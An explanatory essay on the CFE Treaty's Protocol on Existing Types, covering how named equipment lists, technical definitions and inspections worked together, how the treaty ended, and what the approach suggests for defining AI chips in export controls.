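# The CFE Treaty's Protocol on Existing Types: named equipment lists, technical definitions and their lessons for AI chips

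## What the CFE Treaty limited and how it defined it

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, set ceilings on the tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that states could keep between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. Officials call these five kinds of weapon treaty-limited equipment. The sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It entered into force on 9 November 1992. Russia stopped applying it in 2007 and left it in 2023, and almost all the other parties have since suspended it.

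### Origin and ceilings

The two alliances had tried to cut their forces in Europe before. NTI, an American non-profit that works on arms control, traces the effort to talks on troops and armaments in Central Europe that opened in Vienna in 1973. Negotiators got no further than a preliminary figure of 700,000 ground troops and 200,000 air force personnel on each side. Those talks closed on 2 February 1989. Five weeks later, new talks opened in Vienna, covering the whole continent and aimed chiefly at equipment.

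The preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, as published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1993), commits the signatories to a balance of forces at lower levels and to eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack". The choice of weapons follows from that aim, since an army cannot seize territory quickly without heavy armour and the guns and aircraft to support it. *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023), from the think tank FPRI, gives similar reasoning, that a stable balance in offensive forces would leave both alliances less able to strike by surprise or begin a large offensive.

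Each alliance, which the treaty text calls a "group of States Parties", received the same ceilings.

| Category | Each group | Of which in active units | Any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

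Ground equipment above the active-unit figure had to be kept in designated storage sites, each enclosed by a continuous fence with no more than three gates. The cap on any one state was meant to be about a third of the total in the area. For tanks it is (13,300 of 40,000), but for aircraft and helicopters it is nearer 38 per cent. A vehicle's category also mattered, because there were limits within the overall limits. Of a group's 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or "heavy armament combat vehicles" (lighter armoured vehicles with a gun of at least 75 mm), and no more than 1,500 could be the latter. Lower limits also applied to tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery in particular zones. For example, each group could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units in the central zone around Germany, and no more than 4,700 on Europe's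 northern and southern flanks.

States had 40 months from entry into force to get down to these numbers. They could destroy the surplus or, depending on the category, convert it to civilian use, put it on static display or use it as a ground target. The treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 pieces of equipment, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a history in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Graef notes that estimates start at 50,000, depending on the period. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) gives a figure of more than 72,000 after twenty years.

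### Where equipment counted, and who checked

The treaty's ceilings applied only to equipment inside the "area of application", which was the parties' European land territory from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands but excluding part of Turkey. A tank in Texas or Siberia did not count toward the ceilings, but a state could withdraw from the treaty if another party built up its forces outside the area enough to threaten the balance inside it.

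Every 15 December, each state sent all the others a statement of its holdings as of the coming 1 January. The statement listed the number of each type of equipment at each unit and site, with map co-ordinates accurate to ten seconds of arc (about 300 metres of latitude).

States could then send inspectors to check those figures, and had to admit inspectors from other states, up to agreed quotas. Simonet, who advised the French delegation in Vienna on the treaty, counts more than 5,500 on-site inspections in the first twenty years of the treaty.

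All the parties sat in the Joint Consultative Group, which met to address questions of compliance and interpretation and to update the treaty's equipment lists. It decided by consensus, so any party could block a decision.

### The definition of a battle tank

Article II of the treaty contains the definitions. The one for battle tanks, which has two main parts and a supplementary clause, shows how the negotiators wrote them.

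The first part of the definition is functional. A battle tank is a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle "capable of heavy firepower", mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at its target. It has "high cross-country mobility" and "a high level of self-protection", and it is not designed and equipped primarily to carry troops. The definition also describes such vehicles as the principal weapon of tank formations.

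The second part is numerical, apart from a requirement that the vehicle run on tracks:

- an unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes;
- a gun of at least 75 mm calibre;
- a gun that can turn through 360 degrees.

A vehicle either passes or fails these tests, and the results don't always match ordinary usage. The Soviet PT-76, a light amphibious tank with a 76 mm gun in a rotating turret, passes on the gun but fails on weight, at around 14 tonnes. The SU-100, a Second World War tank destroyer, is heavy enough and has a 100 mm gun, but the gun is mounted in the front of the hull and cannot turn all the way round. The signatories classified both as heavy armament combat vehicles.

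The treaty had to define weight because a tank's weight depends on what is in it and on it. Under Article II, "unladen" weight excludes ammunition, fuel, oil, spare parts, tools, snorkelling gear, and the crew and their kit. It also excludes removable reactive armour, the explosive blocks that crews fix to the outside of a tank to disrupt incoming warheads. Otherwise, a vehicle near the weight threshold could have changed category whenever its crew added or removed the blocks.

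Article II doesn't define how much mobility is "high" or how much firepower is "heavy", and a government that wanted to declare fewer tanks could have exploited that vagueness. But these functional terms also distinguish vehicles that weight and calibre thresholds can't. The Soviet BMP-3, an infantry fighting vehicle, has tracks and a 100 mm gun in a fully rotating turret. It weighs over 18 tonnes in fighting order, so its unladen weight is close to or above the treaty's threshold. On the numbers alone it looks a lot like a tank, but it belongs in a different category because its main job is to carry an infantry squad.

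The numerical part of the definition covers only tracked vehicles, so an army could have put a tank's gun and turret on wheels and kept the result off the tank count. The supplementary clause closes that gap by also counting as a battle tank any wheeled armoured fighting vehicle "entering into service" that meets all the other criteria. The phrase exempts the wheeled gun vehicles that armies already had in 1990 but covers later ones, including those not yet designed. Similarly, any future large-calibre direct-fire weapon with an effective secondary ability to fire indirectly, at targets the crew cannot see, would count against the artillery ceiling.

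### Why a definition was not enough

A ceiling of 20,000 tanks is meaningful only if both sides agree on what counts as a tank. Suppose a regiment declares 40 tanks and 10 heavy armament combat vehicles, and inspectors find 50 vehicles on the site. If they judge the ten to be tanks, they will consider the declaration false even though the regiment has hidden nothing. Across a whole army, such disagreements can lead one side to see a treaty violation where the other sees full compliance. The host could not settle the matter by its own declaration, because under Article XIII receiving another state's data did not imply accepting it.

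The definition in Article II gives inspectors a common standard, but it is hard to apply by looking at parked vehicles. An inspector can see whether a vehicle has tracks and a turret, but not what it weighs unladen, and whether it has "a high level of self-protection" is a matter of judgement even with the blueprints. With only the definition to go on, the same argument about the same vehicle could have recurred at every inspection.

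The signatories also agreed on the Protocol on Existing Types, which officials often shorten to POET. This part of the treaty lists by name the equipment already in service and assigns each item to a category. An inspector who finds a T-72 does not have to weigh it, because all the parties agreed in 1990 that a T-72 is a battle tank.

### How the treaty ended

The treaty was out of date by the time it entered into force, because it balanced two alliances and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, had dissolved, along with the Soviet Union. In November 1999 the parties, by then thirty, signed an adapted version that replaced the group ceilings with a ceiling for each country. It never took effect because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia had promised those withdrawals at the summit where the adapted version was signed, but did not accept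 them as a condition for ratification.

In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia would suspend the treaty. *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007) passed on a Russian Foreign Ministry statement that called the treaty "hopelessly outdated" and announced a halt to information-sharing and inspections. The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Several parties objected that no clause in the treaty allows suspension. Russia replied that a right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors, but they continued to apply the treaty among themselves and with the remaining parties.

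Russia formally withdrew much later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the depositary's official record, dates Russia's notice to 9 June 2023 and its departure to 7 November 2023, after the 150 days that the treaty requires. (NTI gives 10 May 2023, but according to Graef, Putin only began the domestic legal process that day.) On 7 November, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it "for as long as necessary". The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023. Sullivan's (2023) *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* argued that it would be unacceptable for the treaty to constrain the allies while Russia, at war in Ukraine, was free of it.

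Other governments followed. Graef counted 19 notices of suspension among the 29 remaining parties at the end of 2023. The Dutch record now shows 26, the latest from Kazakhstan on 2 December 2025. Only Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine have sent none, and Graef reports that Ukraine in effect stopped applying the treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022. In principle a suspended treaty can resume, and several governments said they chose suspension over withdrawal for that reason. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE* calls resumption "largely a theoretical option", which seems right while the war lasts and probably for a good while afterwards.

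The definitions did not cause the treaty's collapse. When Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, it cited NATO's enlargement, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and the deployment of troops and weapons, not the definitions in Article II. Graef says the failure to adapt the treaty to new military technology helped make it less relevant, but he also attributes that failure to political differences.

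### The same problem with AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, usually in a data centre. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of them, so they are an obvious target for a government that wants to slow a rival's progress in AI. The United States has controlled exports of the more powerful ones to China since 2022. But the term "AI chip" is as inexact as "tank". Many of these processors descend from graphics chips for video games, and a gaming card can run AI models too. A government that restricts AI chips therefore has to specify which ones count, precisely enough that the manufacturer, the exporter and the customs officer all classify a given product the same way. It can use a formula for calculated performance, much as Article II uses weight and calibre, or it can name the products.

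## How the Protocol on Existing Types named equipment

The Protocol on Existing Types fills eleven pages of the treaty text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published. Section I lists the equipment that counts against the ceilings. Section II lists equipment that does not count, but that states had to report and inspectors could examine. Section III requires each state to give the others photographs and technical data for its listed equipment, in a format set out in an annex. Section IV covers responsibility for the data and updates to the lists.

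The most detailed guide to these provisions is the US government's article-by-article analysis, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. It is one government's interpretation and did not bind the other 21 signatories.

### The lists

Section I lists battle tanks first, followed by armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The tank list has 24 entries, from the American M-1 to the Romanian TR-580, but only 21 different types, because three appear twice. The lists record the equipment the 22 states had on the day they signed, however old it was. They include the Soviet T-34, a tank from the Second World War, and a Skoda howitzer with the model number 1914/1934.

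Every list has two columns without headings. According to the US analysis, the right-hand column generally shows the equipment of the six Warsaw Pact members and the left-hand column that of NATO's sixteen, although the 22 states never formally agreed on this. The Soviet-built T-54, T-55 and T-72 tanks appear in both columns because Germany, a NATO member, had acquired East Germany's equipment when it reunified on 3 October 1990, less than seven weeks before the signing. The MiG-29 fighter and the Mi-24 attack helicopter are in the NATO column for the same reason. The text gives the columns no legal effect, so a T-72 counted as a battle tank whichever army owned it.

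Section II covers look-alikes (vehicles that share a troop carrier's chassis and appearance but cannot carry an infantry squad), primary trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters, and armoured bridge-layers. None of these counts toward the ceilings on the five main categories, though Article XI separately caps the number of bridge-layers in active units.

Inspectors would find this equipment in the same hangars and vehicle parks as equipment the treaty limited, and some of it has a name that differs from a limited type's by one letter. The Alpha Jet A is listed as a combat aircraft in Section I, while the Alpha Jet E is listed as a trainer in Section II. Several helicopters, including the BO-105, are on both an attack list and a support list, and their owners had to classify each one by the weapons it could use.

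A list of names also has to account for armies that call the same equipment by different names. Some entries give the alternatives, such as "OH-58 Kiowa/AB-206/CH-136", which is one light helicopter under three designations. The negotiators seem to have missed at least one case. The rocket launchers include a "BM-22/27" with a calibre of 220 mm and a "Uragan 9P140" with a calibre of 280 mm, but these appear to be the same 220 mm Soviet launcher, listed once under Western labels and once under its Soviet name. The mistake was harmless because both entries count as artillery. Copying can introduce more errors. In the Federation of American Scientists' web copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, some columns are misaligned, and the M115 howitzer, a 203 mm weapon, is listed under 175 mm.

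### The type rule

A sentence below the list of tanks extends it to all models and versions of the listed tanks, which "shall be deemed to be battle tanks of that type". The US analysis calls this a type rule and illustrates it with the M-60. The Protocol has a single entry, "M-60", and the type rule also covers the M-60A1, the M-60A1 RISE/Passive and the M-60A3, which are slightly modified versions that look similar from the outside. The negotiators followed the same principle wherever they could, to avoid long lists of variants.

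The rule also made the list harder to evade. A state could not remove its M-60s from the count by modifying them and giving them a new suffix. A variant that did not exist in 1990 counted as soon as it entered service in the treaty area. Its owner had to notify the other states, but the variant counted even if they had not yet updated the list.

On the US reading, the type rule does not apply where the Protocol provides otherwise. For example, the M60 AVLB, a bridge-layer on the hull of an M-60, has its own entry in Section II as a bridge-layer.

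Article II does not define "type", "model" or "version", so the negotiators could make the lists as fine or as coarse as they chose. The T-54 and T-55 have separate entries, although they are closely related and trained inspectors struggled to tell them apart. The M-1 has one entry for all its versions, including the M-1A1, which has a larger gun. Elsewhere the negotiators split a family because its members belonged in different categories. The Dutch YPR-765 is an armoured personnel carrier in its basic form, but the "YPR-765 (25mm)" is an infantry fighting vehicle, since a cannon of 20 mm or more is one of the features that distinguish the two categories.

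### The exception for look-alikes

Armies use the same hulls for troop carriers, command posts, radio vehicles, mortar carriers and other vehicles. A ceiling on vehicles that bring infantry into battle has little reason to include the other vehicles built on those hulls. The negotiators therefore modified the plain type rule for armoured personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, so that every variant of a listed carrier counts unless Section II lists it as a look-alike.

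The US analysis uses the BTR-40, a light Soviet carrier, as an example. Section I lists the BTR-40 as an armoured personnel carrier, and Section II lists one look-alike for it, a command version called the BTR-40 CP. Every BTR-40 except the CP counts toward the ceiling, including variants that "appear" to be look-alikes and variants that cannot do the job of the standard carrier. If an army had replaced the benches in a BTR-40 with radios, the vehicle would still have counted as an armoured personnel carrier, even though it might have met the definition of a look-alike in Article II.

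One entry therefore covered a whole family of vehicles, but each exempt member needed its own. The American M113 has one line in Section I and about twenty in Section II, including versions for anti-tank missiles, mortars, artillery observation and signals. A government that wanted an exemption had to name the vehicle and get the other signatories to accept the name. If it forgot one, the vehicle counted. As a result, some vehicles with no room for infantry used up places under the ceiling, but governments lost an easy way to cheat by declaring ordinary carriers to be command posts.

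A footnote, the outcome of a bargain with the Soviet Union, made a special case of one carrier, the MT-LB, which states could turn into a look-alike by altering its interior. Another protocol makes an exception to the rule for attack helicopters, exempting up to 100 Soviet Mi-24s equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling for contamination. Heavy armament combat vehicles have no look-alikes, so the plain rule applies to them.

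### Photographs and data

For each listed type, one model or version served as the exemplar, which represented the type in photographs. States had to supply side, front and top views of it. They had to photograph other models only if their exteriors differed significantly from the exemplar's, so one set of photographs could cover a whole family of models, as a single name did in the lists. The side view carried a label with the type's name, the owner's names for all the models the photograph represented, and the technical data.

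The annex set detailed rules for the photographs. They had to be black and white, in sharp focus, and 13 by 18 centimetres, with the equipment filling at least 80 per cent of the frame in one direction. For the side and front views, the camera had to be level with the equipment and either in line with it or at right angles to it. Each photograph had to include a measuring gauge with alternating black and white sections half a metre long, so that anyone with a ruler could work out the size of the equipment. If one section of the gauge measures 10 mm on the print and the vehicle measures 145 mm, the vehicle is about 7.25 metres long.

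Look-alikes by definition resemble a troop carrier from the outside, so an exterior photograph could not show why they should be exempt. States also had to provide a photograph of the interior showing the feature that made the vehicle a look-alike.

The states exchanged all this in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. They also agreed to apply Section III provisionally, so that the duty to provide photographs and data applied before ratification.

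The technical data were sparse. Apart from names, states had to supply only the following:

| Equipment | Data required | Related threshold in Article II |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Main gun calibre, unladen weight | At least 75 mm, at least 16.5 tonnes |
| Heavy armament combat vehicles | Main gun calibre, unladen weight | At least 75 mm, at least 6 tonnes |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicles | Type and calibre of armament | Cannon of at least 20 mm |
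| Armoured personnel carriers | Type and calibre of any armament | As a rule, under 20 mm |
| Look-alikes | Type and calibre of any armament | No gun of 20 mm or more |
| Artillery | Calibre | At least 100 mm |
| Primary trainer aircraft | Type of any armament | None |
| Combat aircraft, helicopters, bridge-layers | None | None |

The required data correspond almost exactly to the numerical thresholds in Article II. Where a definition has a threshold for weight or calibre, the owner had to state the weight or calibre. The definition of a combat aircraft has no numbers, so the owner of an F-16 had to give only its name. Nobody had to disclose armour thickness, range or speed, which probably made the exchange easier for general staffs to accept.

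### Agreement on types, not on data

The first two paragraphs of Section IV limit what the signatories agreed to. Paragraph 1 makes the Protocol an agreement only on the existing types and the categories of data, and paragraph 2 makes each state responsible only for the accuracy of its own data. According to the US analysis, this means that a state accepted the lists without accepting the figures other states had supplied.

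If the Soviet Union had given the wrong weight for the T-72, the United States would not have endorsed the figure by signing, and the T-72 would still have been a battle tank because it was on the list. The 22 governments could therefore settle the lists without first checking the weights and calibres on hundreds of photographs, and none of them could use an error in the data to argue for taking a listed vehicle off the count.

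### Using the list at an inspection

The lists and photographs were only useful to people who could recognise the equipment. This was difficult at first, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the CFE Treaty*, Harahan and Kuhn's history of the American inspection agency. Lieutenant Colonel David Gessert, the agency's first team chief for the treaty, recalled that his Air Force maintenance specialists "didn't know tanks, our own tanks, let alone Russian tanks".

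According to the chapter on *Equipment Recognition Training*, the agency recruited weapons specialists from the US military mission in Potsdam, who knew the Soviet and East German armies well. They gathered photographs from government departments, allies and commercial publications, took more themselves, and built a course around them. To qualify, every inspector had to identify all Soviet, East European and American treaty-limited equipment. Team members also studied the types in Section II, which had to be reported but were not limited, bringing the total to more than 400 items. Further training, mainly for the weapons specialists, covered the thousands of items that the treaty did not list, from communications vans to motorcycles.

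The Bundeswehr still teaches these skills. Its *International Course Schedule 2027* includes a two-week course in recognising weapons relevant to arms control and an inspection course based on the CFE Treaty.

The first American inspection took place in July 1992 at a tank depot in Buy, north-east of Moscow, when the parties had just begun to apply the treaty provisionally. According to Harahan and Kuhn's chapter on the *First U.S. Inspection*, the nine-member team brought maps, checklists, copies of the treaty and the photographs that the inspected side had supplied of its equipment. The inspectors counted everything twice.

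At Buy, Russian escorts told the Americans to expect 361 T-54 tanks and 308 T-55s, but the Americans counted 254 and 417. The totals, 669 and 671, almost matched, and both sides attributed the difference of two to an accounting mistake. One side or the other had misidentified more than a hundred tanks because the many variants of the two types were hard to tell apart. These errors did not affect the count against the treaty's ceiling, because both types are battle tanks. Mistaking a troop carrier for a look-alike would have affected it, but the figures for those vehicles were nearly free of errors.

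The lists also helped the negotiators decide where inspectors could go. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, escorts could keep inspectors out of a building, or part of one, if its only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide and it did not normally hold treaty equipment. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the limit was two metres because the smallest towed gun covered by the treaty was wider than that when assembled, and the smallest tanks, armoured vehicles, aircraft and self-propelled guns would not fit through such a door, though some small mortars would. The negotiators could not have worked this out from the definitions alone, which set no minimum width.

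Suppose an inspector finds an unfamiliar armoured vehicle with eight wheels and several aerials. The photographs show that it has the hull of a BTR-60, a Soviet troop carrier in Section I. Under the modified type rule, the vehicle counts unless it is a look-alike listed by name. The escorts say it is an R-145, and the inspector finds "R-145" among the BTR-60 entries in Section II.

The inspector can then test the claim by looking in from outside to confirm that the vehicle cannot carry an infantry squad. The escorts must open the doors or hatches on request, but may cover sensitive equipment first. The inspector can also compare the view with the interior photograph that the owner supplied. If the escorts had given a name that was not on the list, the vehicle would have counted as an armoured personnel carrier even without seats, at least on the American reading.

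For most other equipment, inspectors had no right to look so closely. The general rule allowed them only enough access to confirm by eye the number of items and their "type, model or version". The US analysis reads this narrowly, as covering models and versions only where the Protocol on Existing Types lists them. Because the Protocol lists only "F-16", inspectors could not demand access to find out whether an F-16 was an A or a C. Under the type rule, the variant did not affect the count, and the owner could keep it private.

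If the vehicle matched none of the photographs, it might be one of the thousands of things outside the treaty or a new type that its owner should have reported. Inspectors could ask the escorts for an explanation and take measurements, which a member of each team had to confirm on the spot. They could check a gun's calibre with a tape measure, but they had no right to bring scales. The equipment they were entitled to bring included binoculars, cameras, torches, compasses and laptop computers, and anything not on the list needed the host's approval. For an unlisted vehicle near the 16.5-tonne threshold, they would often have had to rely on the weight the owner gave them.

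Inspectors who were not satisfied with the escorts' explanation could record an "ambiguity" in their report, with instant photographs as evidence. Harahan and Kuhn's chapter on *Declared Site Access* describes how this worked in a dispute over access to buildings and grounds. In September 1992, at a Russian regiment's base at Novyy, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz declared an ambiguity because the escorts had kept his team out of areas he believed it could inspect. Colonel Pavlenko, the chief escort, objected that the procedure was for questions about limited equipment and objective facts. Karcz replied that the head of the inspecting team decided whether to record an ambiguity, and the head of the escorts decided how to respond. The inspectors could not make Pavlenko open the disputed areas, but the American ambassador raised the case in the Joint Consultative Group later that month, and Russia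 began to correct its site data in December.

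## Which governs when the definition and the list disagree

The CFE Treaty has no clause specifying whether the definitions in Article II or the lists in the Protocol on Existing Types take precedence. In 1990 there was little need for one, because the negotiators had used the definitions to draw up the lists. According to the US government's analysis of Article II, sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), they wrote the numerical part of the tank definition to decide which vehicles then in service were tanks. The analysis describes the lists as "keyed" to the definitions. Conflicts were more likely later, when an army introduced an unlisted vehicle or rebuilt a listed one.

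### The four possible cases

A piece of equipment may or may not meet one of the definitions, and its name may or may not be on the list.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets a definition** | Counts (T-72) | Counts, and the owner must report it (Centauro) |
| **Fails the definitions** | Probably counts until the parties change the list (BRM-1) | Does not count (BRDM-2) |

The definition and the list agree on the T-72. The Centauro, a wheeled Italian vehicle with a 105 mm gun, was still under development when the 22 states signed the treaty, so it was not on the lists, which covered only existing types. But according to the US analysis, the negotiators had agreed that it would count as a battle tank once it entered service, and they added the clause on wheeled tanks for that reason.

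France's VBC-90, another wheeled gun vehicle, was not on the lists because only French paramilitary forces held it. France still had to report it. If the army had taken it over, it would have counted as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

The BRM-1 is a Soviet reconnaissance vehicle based on the BMP-1. It carries scouts and their instruments instead of an infantry squad, so it does not fit the definition of an infantry fighting vehicle. Its 73 mm gun is too big for a look-alike and 2 mm below the minimum for a heavy armament combat vehicle. It would have fit none of these categories on the definitions alone, but it counted under the treaty because the Protocol lists it beside the BMP-1 as an infantry fighting vehicle.

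The BRDM-2, a Soviet scout car armed with machine guns, is on none of the lists, although the Warsaw Pact armies had large numbers of them. It meets the opening sentence of the definition of an armoured combat vehicle, which requires only armour and cross-country mobility. According to the US analysis, this general sentence takes precedence over the three narrower definitions below it. Read literally, that would bring in the BRDM-2, but the negotiators evidently treated the three narrower definitions as covering the whole category.

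### The case for the definition

The main argument for the definition comes from Article III, the treaty's counting rule. In the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the rule applies the ceilings to all tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in the treaty area "as defined in Article II". It does not mention the Protocol. It exempts equipment that is:

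- in manufacture, or undergoing tests as part of it;
- in use only for research and development;
- part of a historical collection;
- out of service and awaiting disposal;
- awaiting export, or refurbishment for export;
- in the hands of internal security forces (for some categories only);
- in transit through the area for no more than seven days.

These exceptions depend on who holds the equipment, what it is for or where it is going, not on whether its name is on a list.

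A state could use the exceptions only in line with its normal practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a copy of the US commentary on the rule, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research before the treaty and then claimed an exemption for 500. In the US view, the state claiming an exemption bore the burden of proof. The Soviet Union at first argued that the rule did not cover tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery held by its naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket and civil defence forces. The disagreement delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union agreed in June 1991 to apply the rule broadly in future.

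Article III is strong evidence that an unlisted tank counts toward the treaty's limits. It is weaker evidence that a listed vehicle is exempt if it fails the definition, because under Article II's second paragraph, existing types "are listed in the Protocol on Existing Types". A government defending the list could argue that Article III's phrase "as defined in Article II" includes that paragraph too.

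The rules on updating the lists are better evidence that the definitions govern than the American description of the lists as "keyed" to the definitions. That description explains where the lists came from, but a list can be binding however it was compiled. The updating rules required states to report any new type that met a definition, which implies that equipment could fall under the treaty before it was listed. Updates also did not count as amendments, so they needed no ratification. If a tank had counted only once it was listed, every addition would have enlarged a state's obligations without its parliament's approval. The arrangement makes more sense if the tank already counted and the update merely recorded it.

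At their review conference in May 1996, the parties agreed to correct "any inaccuracies" in the lists, including by removing types that "do not meet Treaty criteria" (final document, printed in the Dutch Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Tractatenblad van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden*, 1996). It is hard to see how an entry could be inaccurate, apart from misprints, if the list itself decided what counted. But the parties left the removals to the Joint Consultative Group, where each had a veto, and did not declare the faulty entries void in the meantime. So the definitions were the standard for correcting the list, but an uncorrected entry may still have been binding.

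The text contains one direct contradiction, over ambulances. An M113 ambulance is a version of the M113, a listed troop carrier, and is not among the M113's listed look-alikes. It should therefore count under the type rule, by which a listing covers every variant. But Article II, citing the Geneva Convention's protection of ambulances, provides that ambulances of this kind "shall not be deemed" armoured combat vehicles or look-alikes.

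The 1996 conference asked the Joint Consultative Group to consider "enhanced transparency measures" for ambulances on such hulls. That suggests governments were not counting these ambulances and some of their neighbours were uneasy about it. The definition seems to have prevailed over the list here, though perhaps only because lawyers generally let a specific exception override a general rule.

### The case for the list

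In legal drafting, to "deem" something true is to treat it as true whether or not it is. Under the type rule, variants of a listed tank "shall be deemed to be battle tanks of that type". If each variant also had to pass the tests in Article II, this wording would have very little effect.

For tanks, the sentence can be read as settling only which type a variant belongs to, so that an M-60A3 is declared as an M-60. That narrow reading doesn't work for troop carriers, because their rule makes an exception for variants on the look-alike list. If failing the definition of a carrier were enough to exclude a variant, there would have been no need to list the look-alikes.

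The other textual argument is that Article I makes the Protocol an "integral part" of the treaty. This gives the lists the same legal force as the articles, so they cannot be dismissed as an appendix, but it does not settle which prevails. The US analysis uses the same clause to show that the definitions apply throughout the protocols.

Article VIII of the treaty is stronger evidence that the list governs. States could reduce their holdings to the ceilings "only by means of" the agreed procedures, such as cutting up a tank, and the specific types subject to reduction "are listed" in the Protocol. Article IX allowed equipment to leave service otherwise only by decommissioning, and it limited how much decommissioned equipment a state could keep. A government therefore could not shrink its holdings by altering listed vehicles in its own way and declaring that they no longer met the definition.

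Most of these provisions fit the reading that equipment counted if it either met the definition or was on the list. But a look-alike was exempt only if its name was on the look-alike list and it could not carry an infantry squad. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* gave inspectors the right to determine that a vehicle could not carry a squad, which would be pointless if the name were enough. So an army could not put the benches back into a listed radio vehicle and still leave it out of the count.

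No court could confirm this reading. A state that disagreed could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, where both it and its opponent had a veto. According to the analysis transmitted by the White House, if the owner of an unreported item could not satisfy the other states about it, those states could take whatever action the treaty or international law allowed.

### A new tank at 16.4 and 16.6 tonnes

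Suppose an army in the treaty area introduces a new light tank in 1995. It runs on tracks and has a 105 mm gun in a rotating turret, but it is not on the list.

A new vehicle that weighs 16.6 tonnes unladen passes the numerical tests. If nobody disputes its firepower, mobility or protection, it counts as a battle tank from the day it enters service, even if the other states never list it.

At 16.4 tonnes, the vehicle is 100 kilograms too light to count as a tank. But it has a gun of at least 75 mm and weighs more than 6 tonnes, so it is still limited by the treaty as a heavy armament combat vehicle. The weight saving moves it from a category in which the alliance may hold 20,000 vehicles to one in which the alliance may hold 1,500. An army with room to spare under its tank ceiling might well prefer the heavier version.

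Another government might insist that the lighter version is also a battle tank, because it does a tank's job. The US analysis offers some support for this, arguing that the functional description of a tank takes precedence over the numbers because the numerical paragraph is indented beneath it. It gives the example of a future vehicle with a gun of less than 75 mm but greater capability.

The indent is weak support for a legal argument. The numerical paragraph is worded as a requirement that battle tanks "weigh at least 16.5 metric tonnes unladen weight", and the clause on wheeled vehicles also requires them to meet "all the other criteria". Even the US analysis suggests only that the vehicle in its example "might very well be deemed a battle tank", and that the Joint Consultative Group could change the numbers by consensus. That consensus would have to include the state that owns the 16.4-tonne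 vehicle, so unless that state agreed, the vehicle would almost certainly remain a heavy armament combat vehicle.

Now suppose the parties add the lighter version to the list as a heavy armament combat vehicle, and a few years later its owner welds on 200 kilograms of armour. Under the definition it is now a battle tank, but under the type rule it is a new version of a listed heavy armament combat vehicle, so it remains in that category. The two categories count against different limits, and the treaty does not settle which limit applies.

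The negotiators had already faced a similar case with Norway's NM-116, an American M-24 light tank rebuilt with a 90 mm gun. The Protocol lists the M-24 as a heavy armament combat vehicle and the NM-116 separately as a battle tank. A separate entry would also have solved the problem for the hypothetical tank, if its owner agreed.

### A troop carrier without its seats

Suppose an army removes the benches from some of its BTR-60s, a Soviet armoured personnel carrier listed in the Protocol, and fills the space with racks of batteries. The Protocol's list of BTR-60 look-alikes does not include this new version.

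Article II defines an armoured personnel carrier as a vehicle "designed and equipped" to transport an infantry squad. The battery carrier was designed for that but is no longer equipped for it, so it fails the definition. If the racks really leave no room for a squad, it also meets the definition of a look-alike. It should therefore not count under the definitions, but it should under the list, as in the BTR-40 example from the US commentary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

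The list has the better claim to govern here, and the best evidence is the bargain over the MT-LB. The Soviet army used most of these vehicles to tow anti-tank guns, and the Soviet delegation wanted them left out of the treaty. NATO agreed to exempt those that the Soviet Union modified by removing the infantry squad's seating on the left and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to make these changes.

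The Soviet Union reported that all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs had already become look-alikes by the time it signed. NATO conceded a special footnote for the MT-LB, which the Soviet Union would not have needed if removing the seats had been enough to exempt any carrier.

The state that owned the battery carriers could report the new version and ask the other states to list it as a look-alike. Until they agreed, each vehicle counted toward the ceiling.

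### Lists with little or no definition

For some equipment, the parties had to rely almost entirely on a list. Article II excludes "primary trainer aircraft" from the definition of combat aircraft and "unarmed transport helicopters" from that of combat helicopters, but it defines neither term. The only guidance is in the headings above the two lists in the Protocol. Primary trainers are aircraft designed and built for basic flying training, with no more armament than pupils need to learn to deliver weapons. Unarmed transport helicopters are those "not equipped for the employment of weapons". The US commentary calls these headings "working definitions".

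The headings were needed because a helicopter's name did not always identify its category. The Chinook, the Puma and the Sea King each appear on both the list of combat support helicopters and the list of unarmed transport helicopters. A given Chinook could be classified only by the equipment on board. The classification made little difference, since neither group counted towards the ceilings.

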